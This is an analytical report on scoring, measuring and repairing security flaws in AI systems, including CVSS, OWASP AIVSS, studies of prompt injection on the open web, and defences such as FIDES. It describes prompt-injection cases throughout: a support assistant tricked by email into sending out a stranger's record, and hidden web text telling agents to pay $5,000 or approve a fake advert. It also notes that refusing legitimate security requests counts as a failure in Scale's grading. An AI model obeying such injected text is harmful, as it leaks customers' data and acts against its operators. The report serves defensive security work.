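CVSS suits a repeatable software flaw such as the one in MOVEit. For the support assistant, an assessor would probably record an attack over the internet that needs no account on the company's systems, no help from the victim and no special conditions, with a high loss of confidentiality. Under version 4.0, that scores 8.7, which is rated High. The score is the same whether the attack works in 3% of attempts or 90%, because no CVSS metric records the success rate. The closest metric, attack complexity, can only be "low" or "high".

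CVSS fits social harm even less well. If the assistant sends a customer an abusive reply, no data leaks, no record changes and the service stays up. The assessor has to answer "none" to every question about damage, so the score is zero. An image generator that draws every boss as a man would also score zero. CVSS doesn't measure these harms, but a reader could easily mistake the zero for a finding that there was no harm.

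*SkillVetBench* (2026), a paper on add-on instructions for AI agents, notes that CVSS also doesn't measure how easily a prompt can hijack a system. *CORTEX* (2025) cites criticism that CVSS works poorly for AI systems whose behaviour drifts over time. Both papers propose their own scores, which creates some incentive to find fault with CVSS.

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) scored 56 attacks on language models using CVSS and three other general-purpose schemes. The set included eight attacks of each of seven types, such as jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning. The scores barely varied from one attack to another, though schemes with more general questions separated the attacks somewhat better than those with rigid, specific ones.

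This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Three language models did the scoring. The researchers reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged their results, which tends to pull scores towards the middle. As a check, the models also scored nine known software flaws and reproduced the official CVSS answers exactly for seven of them. But those answers had been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. The bigger problem is that the study scored attacks, not findings in particular products. The severity of prompt injection depends on the product, as the chatbot without tools shows, so it may be reasonable for a scheme to give similar scores to attacks with no product attached.

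### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft rates flaws with a "bug bar", a table that matches types of flaw to levels of severity. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to it for machine learning. Microsoft (2023) added categories for AI so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss reports in the same terms.

In Microsoft's current classification, a prompt injection is Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. The severity drops one level, to Important, if the user has to click on something. If the attacker can only influence the text the model produces, the classification assigns no severity.

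For attacks that extract information, the rating depends on how confidential the information is. Copying a highly confidential model is rated Critical, while copying a public one is rated Low. Getting a product to reveal its standing instructions doesn't count as a vulnerability on this scale, but 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for generative AI, treats it as a breach of confidentiality. 0DIN also rates prompt injection anywhere from Low to High.

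Microsoft handles harmful content separately, classifying it as in or out of scope for investigation without rating its severity. Its staff consider how detailed the model's response is and whether the information is already available elsewhere, which is close to the counterfactual test. This avoids giving hate speech a meaningless security score, but it also means Microsoft has no public way to rank content problems.

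The severity levels affect what researchers earn. Under the Copilot rules in place in December 2024, Microsoft paid only for Critical or Important flaws that its engineers could reproduce. A researcher whose attack works 3% of the time would have to explain that the engineers may need a hundred attempts to reproduce it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) also notes that probabilistic behaviour makes AI flaws harder to classify and report.

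### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS. OWASP released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP reasons that an agent's abilities multiply the harm of an ordinary flaw. SQL injection is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but worse in an agent that can read the database and email the contents to a competitor.

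The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score, then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten traits. These are autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changeable identity, work with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. The formula is:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of traits / 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP says the 0.67 is provisional until organisations report how well their safeguards work.

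The formula fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. With the default multiplier of 0.97, weak safeguards and the maximum for every trait, even a trivial flaw scores at least 9.7, so the score depends almost entirely on the agent. In OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS rates three flaws Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. A company whose findings are all rated High or Critical still has to decide which to fix first.

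Evidence of real attacks makes very little difference to the score. OWASP argues that anyone can quickly turn a demonstrated prompt injection into an attack, because the attack needs no special software. That is plausible for a single flaw, but it means readers can't use the score to separate theoretical risk from operational exposure.

The method is also still changing. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, used version 0.5, which averaged CVSS with the agent score. A flaw that let an agent reuse a payment authorisation scored 8.9 under CVSS and 6.3 under AIVSS. In version 0.8 the traits can only raise a score, so the same flaw would get at least 8.9 before any credit for safeguards. Companies should therefore record the version with each score. OWASP also warns against averaging scores or comparing decimals within a band, since the difference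 between 5 and 6 may not mean the same as the difference between 9 and 10, though its own formula adds and multiplies such numbers.

### One finding under two schemes

OWASP's only example with a low CVSS score involves an online assistant without tools. Over a long series of conversations, an attacker uses prompt injection to shift the assistant's goal, and it starts to give inaccurate answers. The table compares this finding with the support assistant's disclosure of customer records. The support assistant's AIVSS figure assumes weak safeguards, the maximum score for autonomy, language and unpredictability, and half the maximum for tools, context and opacity.

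| Scheme | Assistant without tools gives inaccurate answers | Support assistant sends out a stranger's record |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | 2.1, Low | 8.7, High |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 7.1, High | 9.3, Critical |
| Microsoft | No severity rating | Critical |

The AIVSS and Microsoft ratings agree on the stolen record. They differ on the inaccurate answers because Microsoft rates what the attacker obtained, which was only some influence over text, while nearly 5 of the 7.1 AIVSS points come from the agent's traits, such as its long memory and opacity.

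The High rating also depends on the full point OWASP gives this assistant for self-modification because it "updates its own goal state". However, OWASP's scoring guide reserves a full point for agents that can alter their tools or run code, and gives half a point to agents that can change only their own instructions or settings. With half a point, the score falls to 6.7, which is Medium.

Microsoft's answer seems better for an assistant that recommends films. If the assistant advises patients on doses, inaccurate answers could be extremely dangerous, but neither scheme accounts for who relies on them. AIVSS would give both assistants 7.1 if they were built the same way. OWASP still sensibly advises companies to restrict an agent's autonomy, tools or memory when most of the score comes from the agent's traits, because patching the underlying flaw will barely lower the risk.

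### Rating help for attackers

When someone persuades a model to write an attack program, the target is usually a third party. The model's own data and service are unharmed, so CVSS again has little to measure. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a different method, used by the AI company Scale. Scale's graders give each conversation two scores, one for what the user asked and one for what the model supplied.

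Graders score the request, or "request posture", before they read the reply, because the reply's harmfulness can bias their judgment of whether the request was malicious. They judge a cover story such as "I am a penetration tester" by what the user asks for.

The other score, "capability uplift", depends on what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. If the model only explains an attack, the user must still do the programming and choose a victim. If it supplies working code, the user needs only the victim. Graders score the whole conversation, because attackers often split a job into pieces that each look harmless.

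The two scores together place a finding at P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). When the model writes a working scanner, a program that looks for weaknesses, the finding is medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a victim. If the user names a victim, even describing a method is a failure. Refusing a legitimate request is also a failure, since most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders. Rating only the topic or only the reply would miss these differences.

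However, capability uplift doesn't include the counterfactual test, so a working scanner counts heavily even if the user could have downloaded one for free. Oathout and colleagues' own results suggest that this omission matters, because an attacker whom a frontier model refuses can often turn to another model. In September 2026, they sent 1,849 prompts to six models, and a language model judged whether each reply was both offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, whose weights anyone can download, gave such replies to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

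Those percentages measure how often models complied, without weighting for severity. Each prompt was a single message, so the test couldn't cover tasks split across a conversation. Scale also sells this kind of testing to AI developers.

### Cobalt's penetration-test data

Testers rated 32% of findings in AI products high or critical in 2026, against about 12% in conventional software, according to *The AI Pentesting Pulse* from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. Customers had resolved 38.4% of the AI findings, compared with 77.3% of those in APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The median time to resolve a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 in 2026.

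The underlying study is the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), produced with Cobalt. It draws on more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years, and on a separate survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners. It defines two of the figures more precisely than Cobalt's post does. The 12% is the rate across all penetration tests, apparently including those of AI products, although Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) gives it as the rate for "every other asset class". The 38% is the share of *high-risk* AI findings that customers resolved, not of all AI findings.

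Cobalt also breaks down the AI findings by type. The last column appears to show the share of each type that testers rated high or critical.

| Type of flaw | Share of AI findings | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Insecure output handling (software trusts the model's output too much) | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 6.2% | 28% |
| Excessive agency (the model has more permissions than it needs) | 4% | 37.5% |
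| Insecure plug-in design and model theft | 0.5% | 50% |

Cobalt's post gives no counts, but these percentages would fit a total of about 400 findings. If so, the 50% in the last row is one severe finding out of two.

The 32% and 12% figures are shares of reported findings that were rated severe, so they don't show that AI products contain more severe flaws. If testers report 100 flaws in an ordinary web application and 12 are severe, the rate is 12%. If they report 10 flaws in a chatbot and 3 are severe, the rate is 30%, even though they found fewer severe flaws in the chatbot. The rate for AI products may be higher because their testers report fewer minor problems. Testers also assign the ratings themselves, and two careful assessors can put the same AI flaw in different severity bands, as they did with EchoLeak.

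The sample also includes only companies that paid for an AI test, and some may have ordered one because their product handles sensitive data or because they already suspected a problem. The rate was also 32% in the previous year's report (Cobalt, 2025), so it is probably not a fluke of one year, but the same biases could have affected both years.

In the previous report, customers had resolved only 21% of severe AI findings, compared with 69% of severe findings overall. The AI figure has since risen to 38%, which is a real improvement within Cobalt's data. Cobalt argues that the longer repair time is also good news, because customers fixed the easy flaws in 2025 and moved on to harder ones in 2026. This is plausible but unproven, since slower work on flaws of the same difficulty would also raise the median.

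Cobalt's explanation implies that the median covers only the flaws that customers fixed. If so, it leaves out the 62% still open, and customers had fixed only about a fifth of all severe AI findings within the median time of 36 days. A better measure is the half-life, which Cobalt's page for the *State of Pentesting Report 2026* defines as the time needed to fix half of all findings, including those still open. Across all types of test, the half-life of high-risk findings is 10 days for the best tenth of organisations and 249 days for the worst. Executives may not notice the delay. In the survey, 57% of them said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed.

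Cobalt's test data are useful evidence of which flaws testers find and which ones customers leave open. The data don't include attacks by criminals, so an open prompt-injection flaw counts the same whether hundreds of people have tried to exploit it or nobody has.

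## Measuring what attackers do to deployed AI systems

The testers have shown that a fraudster could get a stranger's address out of the support assistant. To estimate operational exposure, the company also needs to know who can reach the flaw and whether anyone has tried to exploit it. It can work out who has access mostly from its own records. Attempts are harder to count because every source of evidence leaves some out.

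### What the company can see for itself

The work starts with an inventory that lists every AI product, model and toolkit the company runs and records who can send input to each. Anyone with an email account can write to the support assistant, so its flaw is very easy to reach, although the fraudster also needs another customer's account number. An internal assistant that reads only documents written by staff would be much harder to reach. An inventory can miss tools that employees installed without telling anyone, and it contains no information about attacks.

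Vulnerability scanners can fill some of the gaps, but a scanner finds only the flaws its maker has written a check for. In August 2026, Expel, a company that monitors its customers' networks for intruders, looked at whether three big scanner makers had published checks for the riskiest flaws in ten AI tools. Coverage was 60% overall but 22% for Hugging Face's tools, or two of nine possible checks (three flaws, three scanners). Real coverage is probably higher, because Expel counted only one family of checks from one maker, and another maker rarely publishes its identifiers.

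The company's logs are the most direct evidence about its own product, but searching them for suspicious wording has the same weakness as using an automated grader. Suppose the assistant receives 40,000 emails a month, ten of which are attacks. A filter that catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary emails will flag 8 attacks and about 200 harmless messages. Unless someone reads the flagged emails, the company will overestimate the number of attacks by a factor of about twenty.

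Staff can also estimate how many attacks the filter misses. If they read 1,000 randomly chosen emails that the filter passed and find no attack, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of passed emails that are attacks. That still allows for about 120 undetected attacks a month.

It's often better to search the logs for what the system did than for how the email was worded. Any lookup that returned an account not belonging to the sender deserves a closer look. This search would also find honest customers who asked about a relative's order, so a person has to review the results to tell them from attackers. It works only if the logs connect each email to the tool calls that followed.

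The company could then put an exposure entry next to its statement of theoretical risk: "Anyone with an email account can reach the flaw. In 90 days of logs, four lookups returned someone else's account, and all four followed questions asked in good faith."

A decoy system, or honeypot, has no legitimate users, so almost any activity on it is suspicious. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploited flaws, runs real but deliberately vulnerable machines that it calls canaries. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 CVEs with newly confirmed exploitation in the first half of 2026, and the canaries recorded attacks on 61 of them.

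Decoys mostly attract attackers who scan the whole internet for easy targets. A criminal who wants one company's customer records will attack that company directly. It's also hard to build a convincing decoy of an AI assistant, because attackers are drawn to the real users and private data. A company could instead plant an invented customer's record in its live database and raise an alarm if the assistant looks it up. This would probably catch a fraudster who tries account numbers in sequence, but not one who has a list of real numbers.

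### Incident reports and threat intelligence

The public learns of an incident only if the victim notices it, traces the cause and publishes an account. Prompt injection may be especially hard to trace, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary request from the assistant. Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, but it can't rule out an attack that left no evidence.

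Threat intelligence companies collect evidence from many networks, so they can see attacks that a single victim would miss. But their counts depend on where they look. According to Garrity, 79 different sources were the first to report exploitation of at least one of the 495 flaws. Patchstack was first for 70 and CISA for 19. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for a third of the total. Garrity links the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to Patchstack and two other companies, which began assigning many more CVE numbers to flaws in plug-ins for WordPress, a content management system. Attackers may have exploited similar flaws before, when fewer of them had numbers. If more researchers start watching AI software, the number of AI flaws reported as exploited will probably rise even if attacks do not.

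Reports on "AI threats" also tend to mix attacks on AI systems with criminals' use of AI against other targets. For example, Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* describes attackers using AI to research flaws and develop malware, which is a real problem but not evidence that anyone is attacking the support assistant. One of VulnCheck's figures is easy to misread in the same way. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, or 1.3%. Those 14 include flaws in Windows and Linux, so the percentage is not an exploitation rate for AI products.

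### KEV and EPSS

The best-organised records of exploitation cover CVEs. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list contains flaws that attackers are known to have used, but it doesn't record how often they used them.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to prioritise vulnerability fixes by risk. According to Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules*, the four criteria are whether the vulnerability is listed in KEV, whether the affected machine is exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much technical damage the exploit would do.

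KEV is far from complete. CISA had listed only 12 of the 61 flaws attacked on VulnCheck's canaries. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk Based Vulnerability Management*, points out that CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. Such flaws are common. In VulnCheck's broader list, 23% of the flaws added in the first half of 2026 showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE came out. Yet the median delay between a CVE's publication and evidence of exploitation was 80 days, so a month-old flaw with no such evidence may simply be too new to have any.

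The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. If a company's software contains 20 CVEs with a score of 5% each, attackers should exploit one of them, on average, somewhere in the world during that time. The score is the same for a copy of the software behind a firewall as for one facing the internet, so it doesn't measure the company's own chance of being attacked through that CVE.

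A flaw can be on KEV and still have a fairly low EPSS score, because KEV records past attacks while EPSS estimates the chance of attacks in the coming month. In Expel's tables, two flaws in an AI tool called Langflow have EPSS scores of 29% and 17%, although CISA had already added both to KEV.

Neither source covers the support assistant's prompt injection. The flaw is in one company's product, so it will probably never get a CVE. Some prompt injections in widely used products get one, as EchoLeak did, but most jailbreaks, biased images and bad medical answers don't. The company won't find such behaviour in KEV, even if people exploit it every day.

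### Langflow

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI workflows and agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Some of its functions run code for the user. In CVE-2025-3248, Langflow did not check who was sending a request, so an outsider who could reach the server could make it run code. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on May 5, 2025, and had added five more Langflow flaws by August 5, 2026.

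Expel attributes three of the six vulnerabilities to missing login checks. A fourth let a malicious web page act through the browser of someone logged in to Langflow. In a fifth, Langflow checked that users had logged in but not that they owned the workflow they asked to run.

VulnCheck's canaries recorded some attackers breaking in through two other Langflow flaws. Once inside, the attackers collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. They also installed cryptominers, which use a victim's computing power to earn cryptocurrency, and tried to move on to other machines. Neither flaw was on KEV when Garrity wrote.

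These were conventional access-control failures that attackers could exploit without tricking a model. An AI red team that only sent prompts to an agent built with Langflow could easily have missed them. A penetration tester would normally check whether a server lets unauthenticated users run code. The theoretical risk was control of the server, while exposure included both whether attackers could reach the server and whether they exploited the flaws. A Langflow server that outsiders can't reach has the same CVEs but much lower exposure.

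The stolen credentials could connect the two kinds of AI threat. Taking them from a Langflow server is an attack on an AI system. If the thief then uses them to write scam emails, that is criminal use of AI against other people and should be counted separately.

### Expel's 4.2%

Expel tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in products from 50 AI vendors. In August 2026, it announced that "actual AI exploitation risk" was 4.2%. Its summary table lists 33 CVEs with evidence of exploitation, which is 2.6% of 1,250. Those 33 come from ten tools with a combined 770 CVEs, and 33 is 4.3% of 770. Expel's counts also vary within the same article (LangChain has 82 CVEs in one place and 55 in another), which may explain the remaining difference.

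The number 33 is doubtful because Expel seems to have picked the worst few flaws for each tool and counted only those. Nine of the ten tools have exactly three CVEs with evidence, which Expel introduces as the "top three" for each tool. The tenth, Langflow, has six, all of which are on KEV.

The EPSS scores also suggest that the list was cut off at three flaws per product. The third flaw listed for n8n, a workflow tool, scores 18.72%, while the third for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, scores 2.44%. With 161 CVEs, n8n probably has a fourth flaw that scores at least 2.44%, but the list doesn't include one.

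Expel also counts a broad range of material as evidence. Only nine of the 33 flaws appear in its own table of KEV entries. For the rest, it relies on a mixture of news, vendor notices, EPSS scores and proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an exploit can work. For one flaw in Gradio, a toolkit for building web interfaces to models, the stated evidence is a known proof of concept and an EPSS score of 85%. The proof of concept is evidence of a theoretical risk and the EPSS score is a forecast, so neither is a record of an attack.

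Proof-of-concept code has become weaker evidence of what attackers do as AI makes it easier to produce. CIO Dive reports that VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for about 10,500 CVEs in 2025. AI-generated code accounted for much of the increase over the previous year, and much of that code didn't work. Recorded Future identified only 446 flaws that attackers exploited that year.

The cut-off makes Expel's percentage too low and the loose evidence makes it too high, and there is no way to tell which error is larger. The figure is consistent with most CVEs in AI software showing no public sign of exploitation. It does not measure the chance that attackers will target a given AI product, and a company can learn almost nothing from it about jailbreaks or prompt injections that have no CVE.

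VulnCheck has better data because it counted evidence of exploitation. Of the 495 flaws it listed as newly exploited, 28 were in AI products, and its canaries saw attacks on 10 of those 28. AI products accounted for almost 6% of the total, compared with almost 14% for network edge devices and nearly 9% for operating systems, according to CyberScoop (2026). In the same six months, CISA added only five AI-related flaws to KEV, according to Expel's table, including one in Trivy, a security scanner. VulnCheck sells exploit data, however, so it benefits from finding attacks that CISA missed.

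VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the PDF edition of Garrity's report, names the exploited AI products. The list includes seven of Expel's ten tools but leaves out Claude, Hugging Face and LangChain. This suggests that giving every tool three exploited flaws hides real differences between them, but it doesn't prove Expel wrong about those three, because the list covers only one half-year.

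The canary figures also need careful interpretation. VulnCheck's canaries detected attacks on 36% of the exploited AI flaws but only 11% of the other exploited flaws. Attackers may scan for AI software more indiscriminately, or VulnCheck may run a lot of AI canaries.

Calculating an exploitation rate from the 28 flaws would require deciding what counts as an AI-related CVE. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* gives a total of 6,086 for 2018 to 2025, nearly five times Expel's. The 28 flaws would be about 2% of Expel's total and 0.5% of Trend Micro's, but neither percentage is a proper rate because the 28 cover only six months of new evidence.

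Trend Micro classed 4.4% of all CVEs in 2025 as AI-related, and VulnCheck classed 5.7% of newly exploited flaws in early 2026 as AI-related. Given the different definitions and periods, that gap is too small to mean much. On this evidence, attackers exploit flaws in AI software roughly in proportion to how many there are.

### Prompt injection on the open web

Prompt injections rarely have CVEs, so researchers have to look for the injected text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched a large part of Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. Google published a similar search in April 2026. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, analysed detections from its own telemetry.

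| | Khodayari and colleagues | Google | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, plus targeted searches of two other databases | Monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages, November 2025 to February 2026 | Company telemetry of unstated size |
| Method | Search for 3,963 phrases, then checks by people | Search for phrases, then sorting by Gemini, then checks by people | Analysis of detections, with 12 published cases |
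| Share malicious | About 1% to more than half, depending on the definition | No figure, but a 32% rise over the period | At least a third, rated by intent |
| Confirmed harm | None | None | None |

Injections are still rare on the open web as a whole, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. In Common Crawl, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million, spread over only 285 hosts.

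Only about half of the phrase matches were real injections. Many of the others were in tutorials, documentation and articles about prompt injection, and Google had the same problem. A company that counts matches without reading them will count many of these texts as injections.

The share of injections that is malicious depends on what counts as an attack. Khodayari and colleagues class 58% of their 15,387 injections as attempts to disrupt AI systems, usually by telling the system to produce nonsense such as random numbers. But site operators had placed more than three-quarters of all the injections in their own content, often apparently to deter programs that collect text from websites, which is a different aim from fraud. Only 157 injections were attempts to make a system run a harmful command and 13 were attempts to extract secrets, together about 1% of the total. Another 10% were meant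 to promote a product, a source or a job candidate.

Unit 42 concludes, more alarmingly, that prompt injection is "no longer merely theoretical" and that attackers are actively weaponising it. Attempts to destroy data make up 14.2% of the detections in its chart, and it rates them as critical, its highest rating. Google found similar text telling AI assistants to delete a user's files, but considered it unlikely to work and thought most of the people who wrote it were experimenting or playing pranks. Unit 42 bases its ratings on the writer's apparent intent, so it rates an instruction to delete a database as critical even if the instruction has no chance of working.

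One of Unit 42's cases looks like an ordinary crime. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working against a deployed ad checker. Another page contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, but there is no report that any did.

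The 32% rise Google reported is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. It could be an increase from 25 pages to 33, or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also found little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

All these searches miss some attacks. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and it contains no private email, which a fraudster would use to attack the support assistant. A malicious site can also show its injection only to AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else.

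Short-lived attacks are easy to miss as well. Khodayari and colleagues started from pages that still contained an injection in October 2025, so they couldn't count any that had come and gone before then. Their finding that two-thirds of the archived pages they checked had already contained an injection a year earlier may therefore overstate how long injections last. In January 2026, they revisited pages with injections in the visible part of the code and could no longer find the text in about a third of cases. Some sites had probably changed, and others may have hidden the text from the researchers' browser.

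### What models do with these pages

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether 100 live injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 trials, and people checked every answer.

Small open models followed the injected instruction 4.2% of the time and closed commercial models 0.6%. When software had reduced the page to plain text, the rate was 3.9% across all models and 8% for the small ones. With the page's HTML intact, the rate was 1.1%, probably because the code showed that the text was hidden. Errors also lowered the HTML rate. They ended about a fifth of those trials, mainly because the page was too long for the model. In six trials, a model flagged the injection and then followed it.

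These rates are much lower than those in the adaptive tests described earlier. One would expect this, because most people who put an injection on a website write it once, without knowing which model will read it, and never find out whether it worked. The low rates describe current attacks, while the adaptive tests are better evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

The experiment also tested only summaries, not any actions an agent might take afterwards. A deployed agent has its own instructions, tools and safeguards, and might be easier or harder to manipulate. None of the three studies measured how often deployed agents encountered an injection, followed it and caused a loss. The operators of those agents could find out much of this from their logs, but outsiders can only count the injections attackers have planted.

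### Whether attackers use gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, while researchers concentrate on powerful algorithms. They wrote before most companies had deployed language models, but Microsoft's red team later reached much the same view.

The 2026 evidence is mostly consistent with this. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the jailbreak methods it detected as social engineering, such as text presented as coming from an administrator or as part of a compliance test. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 99% of the injections were simply instructions to do something else, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections. The fake advertisement used invisible characters, encodings and several languages, but mostly to repeat the same handwritten demand for approval.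 The Langflow attackers didn't need to manipulate a model.

However, searching for familiar phrases finds handwritten attacks better than computed ones, because a gradient method can produce a string that contains none of the 3,963 phrases. Khodayari and colleagues considered measuring *perplexity*, or how surprising a text is to a language model, which might have exposed such strings. They had more than a billion pages, and this would have taken too much computation. The company could probably do it for 40,000 emails a month.

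## Repairing AI flaws and checking the repair

Microsoft's engineers removed the faulty code from the video service by replacing its outdated FFmpeg component, so the same malicious file should now fail every time. The support assistant's vulnerability to prompt injection has no faulty line of code to replace. If the developer retrains the model and cuts the share of emails in which injected instructions work from 3% to 0.3%, a fraudster who sends 1,000 emails can still expect about three successes.

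A software patch can be incomplete or introduce a new error, but it usually fixes the error it targets. Retraining an AI model changes parameters that affect everything the model writes, and a filter that checks that text can also make mistakes. Both methods usually make a failure rarer without ruling it out.

### Flaws that no patch removes

Like SQL injection, prompt injection belongs to an old family of flaws. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, argue that programmers controlled the older flaws by changing how systems were built, not by detecting malicious input better. A database can keep commands and data apart because its command language has a formal grammar, but English has no grammar that separates orders from information, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

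*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, treats prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that supports this view: if a model has any chance of producing a certain output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it.

Sinha and colleagues point out that security teams already live with a few flaws like this. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors, which predict what a program will do next and can leak secrets through traces of those predictions. The Border Gateway Protocol, which internet networks use to share routes for traffic, is inherently insecure, but too many networks depend on it to replace it. In both cases, the industry patches the known exploits it can, adds safeguards that make attacks harder, and relies on several layers of defence.

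The comparison supports the same strategy for AI, but engineers understand how Spectre works, whereas AI developers often can't explain why a particular prompt succeeded. On the other hand, Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, unlike the internet, AI systems were not yet locked into insecure designs, so companies could still standardise on safer ones. That will presumably get harder as more companies build on the current designs.

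Sinha and colleagues propose recording an unpatchable AI flaw as a class, and each specific implementation of the attack as a separate vulnerability. Conventional security already does this, with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) listing types of weakness and CVE records covering individual flaws. Microsoft's team filed the FFmpeg flaw under CWE-918 (server-side request forgery), a type of weakness that still exists although the engineers have fixed this flaw.

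For the support assistant, the class "prompt injection through customer email" would stay open as long as a language model reads the emails, but engineers could close the instance "an email can make the lookup tool return a stranger's account" by restricting the tool. A company that tracked both in one entry might close it after blocking a single email, or leave the fixable flaw open because prompt injection has no cure. It seems better to define an instance by the route from the attacker's input to the harm than by the wording of the attack, since testers could report hundreds of new wordings in an afternoon.

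### Repairs outside the model

The simplest repair for the support assistant is to *patch the surrounding software*, here by restricting the lookup tool to the verified sender's own account. The drawback is that customers who write from a new address will have to prove who they are. This kind of repair typically fails because it leaves another route open, such as a second tool that finds orders by postcode. Decades of evidence from ordinary software support it, and engineers can check it by reading the code.

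The company can also *remove a permission*, for instance by letting the assistant email only the customer who wrote in. According to the NCSC, a model that can call tools exposes a company to the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Customers lose whatever the permission allowed; in this example, the assistant could no longer forward a complaint to a courier. Companies can easily remove too little, or so much that the product stops being useful.

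Progent, a research system, automates such limits by checking every tool call against rules that a language model helps write. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues at the company LaunchSafe repeated the test with a small open model and found that the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack tailored to Progent, which succeeded 2.6% of the time.

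The 2.6% is less reassuring than it looks because the new attack was probably not a strong test. It did worse than the old attack, which an attacker who knows the defence could still use. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point and note that they tried only one handwritten template.

A more ambitious repair is to separate untrusted text from actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. When a tool returns a stranger's email, FIDES stores the text and shows the planning model only a placeholder. A second model, which has no tools, can read the email and answer a narrow question, such as whether it contains a meeting request. The planning model then sees only "yes" or "no". Before any consequential action, ordinary code checks the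 labels and blocks the action if free text from an untrusted source could have influenced it.

On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with the final check switched off, and none with it on. But FIDES also completed fewer tasks. Without any attack, it completed between 41% and 59% of the tasks in the benchmark's four settings, compared with between 70% and 99% for the basic agent. A stronger planning model raised FIDES from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES blocked involved reading a file and following the instructions in it, which is also how an injection works.

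The zero depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that the benchmark's attacks used, but a company must label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use. Narisetty and colleagues add that the labels are wrong from the start if attackers trick a user into pasting hostile text into a request. FIDES also protects a system's actions better than its text output, since a malicious email could still make the second model return an empty summary.

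### Approval, filters and retraining

The company could *require approval* from a member of staff before the assistant sends a reply. If the assistant handles 40,000 emails a month and each check takes 20 seconds, staff would spend about 220 hours a month on checks. People who approve thousands of harmless replies also tend to stop reading them, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. An attacker can also try to deceive the reviewer, for instance by making a harmful reply look routine. Asking for approval only when a reply contains an address or changes an account would be more practical. There is much less evidence about how many attacks reviewers would catch than about automatic defences.

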